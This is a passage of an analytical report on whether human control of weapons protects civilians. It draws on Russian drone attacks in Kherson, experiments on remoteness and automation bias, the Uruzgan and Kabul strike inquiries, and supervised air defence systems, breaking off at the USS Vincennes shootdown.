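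The Commission traced the attacks to units across a wide area that used the same methods and all belonged to one command, the "Dnepr" group of forces. A few undisciplined soldiers could not have produced this pattern. In July 2025 the group's commander briefed Russia's defence minister on a system for controlling its drones under "a unified plan" and tracking their use, so his superiors had a way to find out what the operators were doing. The Commission found no sign that Russian authorities had tried to stop the attacks, and concluded that the killings were part of a coordinated state policy.

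These operators could see who was on the screen and could wait, which gave them more information and time than many advocates of human control could hope for. It's less clear whether they had the authority to refuse. The attacks plainly showed no willingness to spare civilians. The operators had very good control of the weapon, and they used it to hit civilians more reliably. A rule that a person must approve each attack would have changed nothing, because a person already chose every target.

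The footage also weakens the argument that watching someone closely makes an operator reluctant to kill. These operators chased and attacked people who were walking a dog or cycling into town. However, the units presumably published the attacks they were proud of. If some operators turned back on seeing a civilian, nobody would have posted the video, and the Commission would probably not have learned of it.

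### What changed while the operator stayed

The three records measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns. The figures for Pakistan are deaths per strike, and Lewis's ratio concerns the share of attacks that harmed anyone. The Commission set out to investigate attacks on civilians, so its cases can't show what share of all Russian drone attacks they make up. But every campaign had human operators, so their presence can't explain why deaths fell in Pakistan or why operators pursued pedestrians in Kherson.

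The rules differed most in the proof they required. Before the near-certainty standard, American officials allowed signature strikes, which were based on behaviour alone. Raman and colleagues give the example of young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. The standard put the burden of proof on officials, who had to positively identify the target. The "red zone" posts reversed that burden by making anyone who moved a target. An operator with the same camera could follow any of these rules faithfully, but would fire at very different people depending on which one applied.

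Training protects civilians only when the people in charge want to spare them. The crews in Afghanistan made mistakes that their own commanders regretted, and better preparation could have prevented some of them. The Russian operators chose their targets deliberately, so more training would have made them better at hitting those targets. Better cameras and longer flight times likewise make it easier to avoid civilians or to target them.

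Rewards are harder to study because armed forces rarely publish what they praise or punish. In Kherson, the operators' videos reached a large audience, which the Commission took as one sign that someone was encouraging the attacks. The videos' reach can't show that publicity caused any particular attack, since the operators may have been following orders they would have carried out without an audience.

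General Stanley McChrystal tried the opposite approach in Afghanistan, proposing a medal for "courageous restraint" to honour soldiers who held their fire to protect civilians. According to Raman and colleagues, the initiative soon failed because, although it saved more civilians, it led to more American casualties. The medal was part of a wider effort to limit force, so these effects can't be attributed to it alone. The trade-off would also be different for a drone crew in a planned strike far from any battle, where the main risk of holding fire is that the target escapes.

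## Laboratory experiments on distance and machine advice

Researchers can't tell from the Kherson videos how many operators turned back, but in an experiment they can count the people who hold back as well as those who go ahead. They have tested whether people harm more readily from a distance, and whether they overrule a machine that is wrong. Most participants were students or members of the public, but two recent experiments used American military cadets.

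### Killing by remote control

The best-known evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to punish another person with what they believed were electric shocks. In a 1965 follow-up, participants obeyed less when the victim was physically closer (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016, *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*). Bringing the victim closer also let participants see and hear more of the suffering, so the result doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of seeing the victim. This distinction matters for drones because their crews are far away but see a lot.

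In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues used ladybirds to test whether distance makes killing easier. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment. The researchers showed 317 undergraduates a fake machine that seemed to grind up insects, gave each student ten ladybirds and asked them to kill at least two. Some students sat beside the machine, while others operated it from another room over a video link. The students in the other room chose to kill more, although no insects actually died. The researchers told half of the remote group that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country, but this made no significant difference.

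When Rutchick's team repeated the experiment, the result for killing was less clear. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, analysed data from 205 students. Those beside the machine killed an average of 4.4 insects beyond the required two, and the remote students killed 5.0. If distance had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 19 times in 100. The study was designed to detect an effect about twice as big, so it could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The remote students did feel less bad about the killing, rating their negative feelings at 5.1 on a nine-point scale, against 5.9 for the others. In 2017 the researchers had found a significant difference in killing but not in feeling.

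Katz and colleagues suggest that distance dulls the unpleasant feelings that would otherwise hold people back. In their data, the students who felt less bad killed more insects. But the students reported their feelings afterwards, and some who had killed many may have played down how much it troubled them. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the weaker feelings or the killing came first.

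Only four of the 219 students who came to the laboratory refused outright, two when they learned that they would be killing insects and two after seeing how the machine worked. More often, students showed restraint by killing some of the ladybirds and sparing the rest. A drone crew ordered to carry out one strike doesn't have that option.

Killing insects is also a poor substitute for killing people. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defends the method because killing an insect is irreversible, unlike giving a non-lethal shock, but accepts that it is probably much less distressing than torturing a person. Petras and colleagues instead had fifteen people play a video game in which they had to shoot soldiers and spare civilians, sometimes from about two metres away and sometimes from high above. Recordings of their brain activity suggested that they were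 less aroused when they saw the targets from above. Another fifteen people, who saw the same scenes but only had to spot the soldiers, did not show this difference. The view from above did not make people shoot faster or make more mistakes, so this experiment links distance to weaker engagement but not to less careful shooting.

### Why a distant target can feel close

If distance protects people from the emotional effects of killing, drone crews should suffer less than soldiers who fight at close range, and some evidence suggests they do. Petras and colleagues cite a US Air Force study in which 4 percent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan ranged from 12 to 17 percent. Katz and colleagues also cite research that found fewer stress symptoms in drone operators than in combat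 soldiers, but they note that a study by Otto and Webber offers a different view.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance on killing, because soldiers in close combat are also in danger. A low rate of disorder also doesn't mean that operators felt no reluctance. Research on moral injury, which Katz and colleagues discuss, suggests that lasting distress often depends less on the killing than on whether the person believes it was necessary and justified. A crew might feel strongly about the people on the screen and still cope well if they are convinced that the strike saved lives.

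How distant an operator feels also depends on more than physical distance. In the 2026 ladybird experiment, remote students felt further from the insects and the machine than the others did, but they did not find the task significantly less vivid or less real. The video link seems to have preserved much of the experience. Those students used the machine once and had no reason to tell one ladybird from another, whereas a drone crew may watch the same man for weeks. Katz and colleagues suggest that such prolonged surveillance may change how a remote operator sees an enemy, but say nobody yet knows how this interacts with remoteness.

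The laboratory evidence modestly supports the idea that distance weakens people's reluctance to harm others, but the support is weakest for the long-planned strikes in which crews know their targets best.

### How researchers measure trust in a machine

An operator who is reluctant to kill the wrong person must still notice that the target is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can prevent this. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. Some air defence crews have made the second kind of error after their systems misclassified an aircraft.

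The classic experiment on machine advice gives people similar tasks with and without a machine's help, and makes the machine wrong some of the time. In a medical example, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants judged twelve emergency cases. They had no help with three cases, and for another three they saw a display that organized the patient's information. For the remaining six, the display also made recommendations on blood transfusion and brain surgery. Each participant saw twelve recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. The researchers needed enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

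That compromise probably makes laboratory results better than they would be with a good system in service. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A targeting system that is wrong once in a hundred proposals gives its users little practice in catching mistakes, and they may have stopped looking for them by the time one occurs.

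People can also trust machines too little, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A commander who wants operators to question software therefore has to avoid teaching them to ignore it.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and part of the aircraft hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI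 algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. How often they deferred to the AI depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, their familiarity with it and whether they had used it. After adjusting for other differences between participants, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that those with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, those with some background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

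These percentages include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake only about half the time when they changed an answer on the algorithm's advice. The rest of their changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent of the changes were corrections. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them decide when to follow the advice. The evidence is thin at the top of the scale, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. The researchers also did not teach anyone about AI, so other differences between participants may explain the result.

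The task was hard for the public. During practice, with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer against an adviser, so the experiment may show how people behave when they have no judgment of their own to rely on.

### The cadets at West Point

Military training might make people defer to machines, because soldiers learn to rely on their equipment and act fast. It might also make them more careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey (2022) who had also attended university and were no older than 25.

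In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to check that advice, the cadets followed it to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include rounds where the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The plausible range for the cadets' figure is about 4 to 12 percent, which is entirely below the public's range.

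Such a reviewer would let through a larger share of wrong targets than even the 8.3 percent switching rate suggests. A cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then heard the AI make the same mistake, had no reason to switch answers. This was recorded as resisting bad advice, but in a real attack the aircraft would still be shot down. The filter model's catch rate would have to count such cases as misses.

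It isn't clear what made the cadets more resistant. Kahn and colleagues credit their military education and training in AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognizing aircraft, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the comparison group, and they had a career reason to take the task seriously. The gap in resistance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. None of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, which makes it harder to argue that knowledge of AI explains the difference. Motivation might explain it. Only 44.6 percent of invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and the more diligent ones may have been more likely to volunteer.

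The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when told that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, but the cadets had no way of knowing that. Kahn and colleagues interpret the higher rate for the tested adviser as a sign of well-judged trust, because a tested system should deserve more confidence. The cadets' response was reasonable, but it also shows that an assurance about testing can make people accept more advice, good or bad.

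According to Kahn and colleagues, cadets rejected correct advice about 44 percent of the time and the public about 45 percent. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds they played with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched a cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often people reject good advice.

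Participants were easier to sway in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), where they had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images while a robot gave its opinion. They reversed their own identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it look more human increased trust only modestly.

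### Advice about whom to sacrifice

A reviewer can check whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, but some decisions about force, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, have no answer to check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of judgment in 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both assistants helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

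The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose one of five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill the fewest people overall, about 4 million instead of 6 million. Each cadet chose once alone, once after the assistant had recommended minimizing total deaths, and once after it had recommended protecting civilians.

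Nearly half of the cadets, 30 out of 62, changed their choice after the first recommendation, although they had thought about the same dilemma moments before. The share was about the same for cadets advised by the robot (49 percent) and by the human assistant (48 percent). Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the assistant recommended the opposite, and 16 returned to their original choice. The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

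This matters for the argument that a person's conscience restrains force. Designers usually expect the machine to supply facts and the operator to supply moral judgment. If a recommendation can move an operator towards accepting more civilian deaths, the operator's judgment is no longer an independent check on the machine. A human adviser had the same influence, though, so military staffs faced this problem long before AI. Software could make it worse by giving every operator the same recommendation, whereas human advisers would probably have disagreed with each other.

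### Remedies

In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti report that the most effective designs make users engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations of how the machine reached its answer are less dependable. If they are too simple or too demanding, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The most encouraging result concerns training, although participants were not randomly assigned to it. Cadets switched to wrong answers 8.3 percent of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2 percent. If training produced all of that difference, its benefit would be large, but a rise in the number of proposals could cancel it, as in the filter model. If software gave cadets 2.2 times as many wrong proposals to review, they would accept about as many in total as the public would at the original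 volume.

Asking people for their own judgment first is an obvious remedy for over-reliance, because it gives them an answer to compare with the machine's. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered before hearing the advice, so the experiments can't show how much this order helped. It probably helped somewhat, which is a reason to expect worse results from targeting software that shows reviewers its proposal first. Neither Horowitz and Kahn's experiment nor the one at West Point tested a forced delay. The West Point results show that a time limit of seven or ten seconds doesn't necessarily make people follow a machine blindly, at least when the task is to compare three features of a single picture.

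### From the experiment to the operations room

Participants in many experiments had little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work similar to their own jobs, some studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and others found none. Military analysts are more like those experts than like online workers, so trained staff with enough time would probably make fewer errors than the public did in these experiments.

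Combat removes some of that advantage. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises several drones while flying. If the drones' software quickly offers a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. Participants in the aircraft experiments had one picture to look at and nothing else to do. They also worked for only minutes, while a military reviewer may check proposed targets for a whole shift. How long reviewers get for each target in war is disputed, especially in Gaza.

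The adviser in these experiments was also very limited, since it gave scripted answers and participants could not ask it for reasons. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI systems tend to fail by producing plausible but false output, which is harder to spot than an obvious malfunction. If a doubtful reviewer could question the system, its answers might reveal a mistake, or they might persuade the reviewer to drop a justified doubt.

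The largest omission in these experiments is rank. A cadet who rejected the AI's advice did not have to explain the decision to a colonel who wanted the target destroyed. Milgram's participants had an authority figure supervising them, but no machine advised them. A drone crew or targeting cell may face both at once, and a junior analyst who doubts the software may also be doubting the commander who chose to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. Staff who followed such procedures would approve wrong targets even without automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical would not help unless the commander also changed the procedures.

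## Investigations of individual drone strikes

Two American inquiries describe in unusual detail how people judge a target during a real attack. Each examined an attack in Afghanistan in which Americans watched civilians for hours and then killed them by mistake. Participants in an experiment judge a target alone, with no commander waiting for an answer, but in a real attack several groups of different rank receive the same video, and some of these groups can contact each other only by text message.

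### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed in western Uruzgan with Afghan soldiers and police, planning to search the area after sunrise. According to CNA, while they waited, they received intelligence that enemy forces were going to attack. A Predator drone then spotted two SUVs driving towards the team. A pickup truck later joined the SUVs, and the three vehicles carried about 30 civilians.

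The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) lists four groups that tracked the convoy for more than four hours: the drone's crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead and the troops on the ground. The groups had different amounts of time to decide. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the gunship's commander warned at 5:31 that he was almost out of fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless he was going to fire.

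Soon after six o'clock the convoy stopped and the passengers knelt to pray. Mother Jones (2011) quotes the drone crew's reaction from a reconstruction by the journalist David Cloud. The camera operator took the prayers as proof that the men were Taliban, saying "This is definitely it, this is their force". The crew's intelligence coordinator added, "They're gonna do something nefarious". Afghan civilians also pray at dawn, so the prayers were not evidence either way. Psychologists call this mistake confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

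The convoy then changed direction several times and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American team. Driving away is evidence against an imminent attack. But the Special Forces thought the vehicles were a Taliban force trying to outflank them, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

The analysts in Florida, known as screeners, were trained to interpret the drone's pictures but could not speak to the troops. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, they sent their conclusions by text chat to the intelligence coordinator in Nevada. The crew then passed information to the troops. The screeners reported children in the convoy. CNA found that this report reached the drone crew but not the troops, and that the crew's descriptions of the convoy were generally more aggressive than the screeners'.

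The crew's wording may have made the children easier to overlook. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (2015), a blog post that retells the attack, suggests that the crew talked about military-age males and adolescents before the strike. Afterwards, the camera operator saw a child in someone's arms and remarked, "Younger than an adolescent to me". The screeners also made mistakes, since the coordinator recalled that they had earlier reported no women.

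The ground commander ordered the attack, and helicopters hit the vehicles with Hellfire missiles, then fired rockets at individual people. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, and radioed that they might have hit civilians. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Some estimates of the deaths are lower, but Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes that the Army made 23 compensation payments to bereaved families.

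Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army inquiry, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed two command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were harmless. The Los Angeles Times reports that General McChrystal punished six officers. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* mentions only the four who received career-damaging reprimands.

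Nobody involved in the Uruzgan attack had everything they needed to refuse it. The ground commander had the authority but did not know about the children, and the screeners who did know could not contact him directly. The drone crew had the screeners' report and a radio, but they had already made up their minds. The helicopter pilots stopped the attack, though they had probably watched the convoy for the shortest time.

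### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The second attack came in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 26 August 2021 a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of American forces in the region, gave reporters a detailed account of what followed, which U.S. Central Command (2021) published. In the 36 hours before the American strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them contradictory. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

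On the morning of 29 August, the Americans were using as many as six Reaper drones to watch a compound they had linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived there, and they followed it for eight hours.

| Time | What the cameras showed | Why it seemed suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men from the car collect a bag at the compound | The airport bomber had used a computer bag |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at another building | At about this time, intelligence says that an ISIS-K leader is dropping off supplies |
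| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the car at the same building | The watchers judge the cargo to be explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man walks up to it | The watchers take the man for a fellow conspirator |
| 16:53 | A Hellfire missile hits the car | A large fireball seems to confirm that the car held explosives |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the second building housed an aid organization's office. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children. CIVIC, an organization that campaigns for civilians in conflict, says three of Ahmadi's children were among the dead and the youngest victim was two. The fireball probably came from a propane tank behind the car.

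The strike team had tried to protect bystanders. They waited until the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it. They thought only two men were present. These precautions would have made sense if the team had been right about the driver and about who was in the courtyard.

The US Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes a classified report by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. He found that the participants had believed the car was an imminent threat, and he attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound but that the team had wrongly connected it with a particular house and car. McKenzie's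 account gives some support to this. He said that ISIS-K had used the first compound and that rockets were fired from it at the airport less than a day later.

Confirmation bias can make long surveillance less useful than it appears. A watcher who treats each stop as a delivery and each container as part of a bomb will feel more certain after eight hours than after one, without having seen anything that distinguishes a bomber from an aid worker. More drones don't help if everyone interprets the pictures the same way. Said's recommendations included a procedure to counter confirmation bias. A strike team could, for instance, assign one member to argue that the suspect is innocent and say what evidence would show it.

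McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but he also said that the team had been under extreme time pressure. Both can be true, because the team followed one car for eight hours, which is a long time but not long enough to learn a man's routine. A few days of watching might have shown that Ahmadi's stops were part of his job. The team also worked to a standard of "reasonable certainty", because commanders classed the strike as self-defence. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard.

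Communication failed in much the same way as in Uruzgan. The support teams operating the aircraft could give the strike team in Qatar context only through a chat system. Said also found that the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. He was studying the video carefully and already knew that children had died, and he cautioned that such details are less clear at the time. But two minutes would have been enough to hold fire if someone had noticed the child and the strike team had listened.

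Said found no violation of law and, according to The Intercept (2021), did not recommend criminal discipline for anyone. He sent his report to the chain of command, which could still dismiss people, retrain them or withdraw their qualifications.

The fear of blame depends on mistakes becoming public, and this one became public slowly. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* draws on papers that the military released under a freedom of information request. It reports that six of nine witnesses in Central Command's investigation had learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one of them within about 20 minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed it had killed three children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, still called the strike "righteous". McKenzie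 admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times had identified Ahmadi as the target.

### Whether control of the trigger prevents mistakes

In a 2018 report for CNA, three years before the Kabul strike, Larry Lewis used the Uruzgan case to challenge a belief common in UN talks on autonomous weapons, that civilians will be safe if a person makes the final decision to fire. He describes a meeting at which one participant worried that an autonomous weapon would not recognize that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis replies that American soldiers didn't always recognize it either. Several times in Afghanistan, they lawfully killed people who seemed to threaten them but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

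Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties in Lewis's Afghan data. It was as common a cause as being near a legitimate target, which many people assume is the main reason civilians die. The Kabul strike involved both problems, since the team mistook Ahmadi for a bomber and did not see the children around him.

American forces also misidentified their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 19 of 109 American casualties came from friendly fire. In one attack near Basra, two American pilots saw something orange on a line of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking them as friendly. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

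Lewis therefore wants people to exercise judgment throughout the process, from planning onwards, so that fewer decisions depend on someone under pressure at the end. His model is the planning changes made in Afghanistan in 2009, after an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians. For example, planners might post snipers in advance so that troops would need to call for artillery or bombs less often. For autonomous weapons, Lewis recommends a "safety net" of careful targeting, policy and testing. He would try such weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water, and allow harder missions only after learning from the easier ones. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly urges the Pentagon to define the human judgment it expects throughout an attack, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous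 weapon.

The evidence shows that human control of the trigger is not enough, but it doesn't show that such control is useless, because Lewis's cases include only errors that people missed. His account of Uruzgan gives a good reason to keep a person at the final step. By the time the pilots saw the bright clothing, every earlier safeguard had failed, and only someone watching the target could still stop the rockets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Lewis cites, accepts that people can exercise control at several stages but thinks they would probably still need to control the final step. Lewis considers human judgment essential for autonomous weapons, although he does not think it requires a person to pull the trigger.

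Lewis also warns against treating the law as a sufficient safeguard. He compares autonomous weapons with early self-driving cars, which a 2015 study found were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars although they were never at fault. The cars obeyed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate other drivers' mistakes. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses Uruzgan to criticize the idea that better compliance with the laws of war is the key to protecting civilians. Operators can make many honest mistakes without breaking the law, as in Kabul, where ten civilians died in a strike that the inspector general considered lawful.

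### A former officer's case for human judgment

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat, although he begins with his own mistake. In August 2009, his US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

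Ramos thinks software might have helped him by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks soldiers can tell these apart using context and social cues, whereas a computer only matches patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things for them to misidentify. These settings are similar to the easier ones Lewis lists.

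Ramos's story supports the part of this argument about blame, because he accepted it immediately and software cannot. It doesn't show that people read context well, because he had good information from several sources and still reached the wrong conclusion. The drone crew in Uruzgan also drew a false conclusion from context when they saw men praying. Ramos's case depends partly on machines doing worse than people in such places, but neither his experience nor the two inquiries can test that, because no machine made the decision in any of them.

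### Attacks that people stopped

In one documented case, the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan halted an attack because of what they saw, which limited the harm, but the first missiles had already hit. The British crew waited an hour and found that a suspected bomber was sowing seeds, and the American drone unit reportedly refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki. Crews can also sometimes steer a guided missile onto empty ground after launch if a civilian appears.

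The British crew probably saved a man's life, and the pilots in Uruzgan may have saved some of the survivors, but the refusal to kill al-Awlaki did not prevent the strike. Someone who counted refusals without checking what happened next would count all three as successes.

Accounts of people stopping a strike usually reach the public one at a time, through an interview, a memoir or a few lines in an inquiry into something else. To work out how often this happens, a researcher would need to know how many strikes commanders proposed, how many people stopped, the reasons they gave, and whether another crew carried out the strike later. McKenzie faced a similar problem when a reporter asked about failures to stop ISIS-K. He said that his forces had thwarted other attacks, but that "it's very difficult to prove the negative".

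### Why disasters are a poor sample

Inquiries examine strikes that went wrong, so they leave out the cases in which human control prevented one. Suppose three armed forces each kill the wrong people in five strikes. In the first force, commanders proposed 100 wrong strikes and people stopped 95 of them. In the second, commanders proposed ten and people stopped five. In the third, commanders proposed five and nobody stopped any. An inquiry into any of the 15 strikes that went ahead could still find the same faults, such as confirmation bias and a warning overlooked in a chat window.

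Some disastrous strikes are also never investigated. The military's first reviews of the Kabul strike got the facts wrong, and journalists quickly contradicted the official account. If the strike had happened on a remote road with no reporters nearby, the military might still count it as a success. The published inquiries therefore omit an unknown number of both failures and successes, and it is unclear which group is larger.

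Said himself warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the problems were limited to this strike, and CIVIC says that such mistakes are not unique. The similarities with Uruzgan partly support the critics. In both attacks, a report of danger led people to suspect an ordinary vehicle, they interpreted hours of harmless behaviour as hostile, and they had to pass on important information by chat. The same weaknesses appearing eleven years apart suggests that they are not just the fault of one bad crew. But both attacks were claimed acts of self-defence under time pressure, so they are a weaker guide to planned strikes on a known person, for which analysts may have days or weeks to check the evidence.

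An audit of ordinary strikes avoids part of this problem because it doesn't start from a disaster. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) audited how Central Command chose and struck its targets, and found that the command had followed military doctrine and its own procedures but could improve its records and assessments of civilian casualties. However, a strike team can complete every required check and still mistake an aid worker for a bomber. To learn how often human control succeeds, auditors would have to take a random sample of proposed strikes, including those that someone cancelled, and find out who the targets were.

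## The record of supervised air defence and loitering weapons

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people picked out the target themselves. Air defence systems have long used software that detects and classifies objects in the sky and can attack them, while a person either approves the shot or has a chance to stop it. These systems are the nearest precedent for the autonomous weapons that governments are now developing. In some cases, their software was wrong and a person could have overruled it.

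The US military automated these functions gradually and eventually fielded weapons that combined all of them (CNAS, 2021). Speed was the main reason. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and navies worried that their crews could not react fast enough. The Phalanx gun entered service in 1980. Now 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind, according to the count used in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

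### How an air defence crew works

A radar picks up an object, and a computer works out its speed and course. The computer checks whether the object is inside the area the battery may fire into and whether it replies to an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. It then shows the object on a screen as a symbol that marks it as, for instance, an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and the crew usually sees only this symbol. Some newer versions of the French Crotale system add an infrared camera, which lets the operator look at the object itself.

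The Patriot, an American missile system, has a control station crew of two or three. In manual and semi-automatic modes, it fires only when an operator decides to. In automatic mode, once the operator sets it to "ready", it can fire by itself unless someone stops it. Hesitating therefore prevents a shot in the first two modes but allows one in automatic mode. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can disappear at machine speed, when approval becomes little more than a brief chance to object. Some difference probably remains, because the system still won't fire in manual mode if the crew does nothing.

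Operators have very little time to intervene. Several short-range systems, including the Crotale and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. The Russian Tor-M1 can take eight seconds and the S-400 nine or ten. The West Point cadets had about as long to judge a single picture, and they had nothing else to watch.

To override the system, an operator must first suspect that the symbol is wrong, and then find other information to check it against. According to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, this is hard because operators have little to do for long periods and then have to act within seconds, and because they may not understand how the software reached its classification. An abort button is enough to put a person on the loop, but it doesn't help with either problem.

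### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just left an airport that military aircraft also used, and it appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent several warnings, which the pilot probably never heard because he was not monitoring those channels. The captain decided to fire at 10:51.

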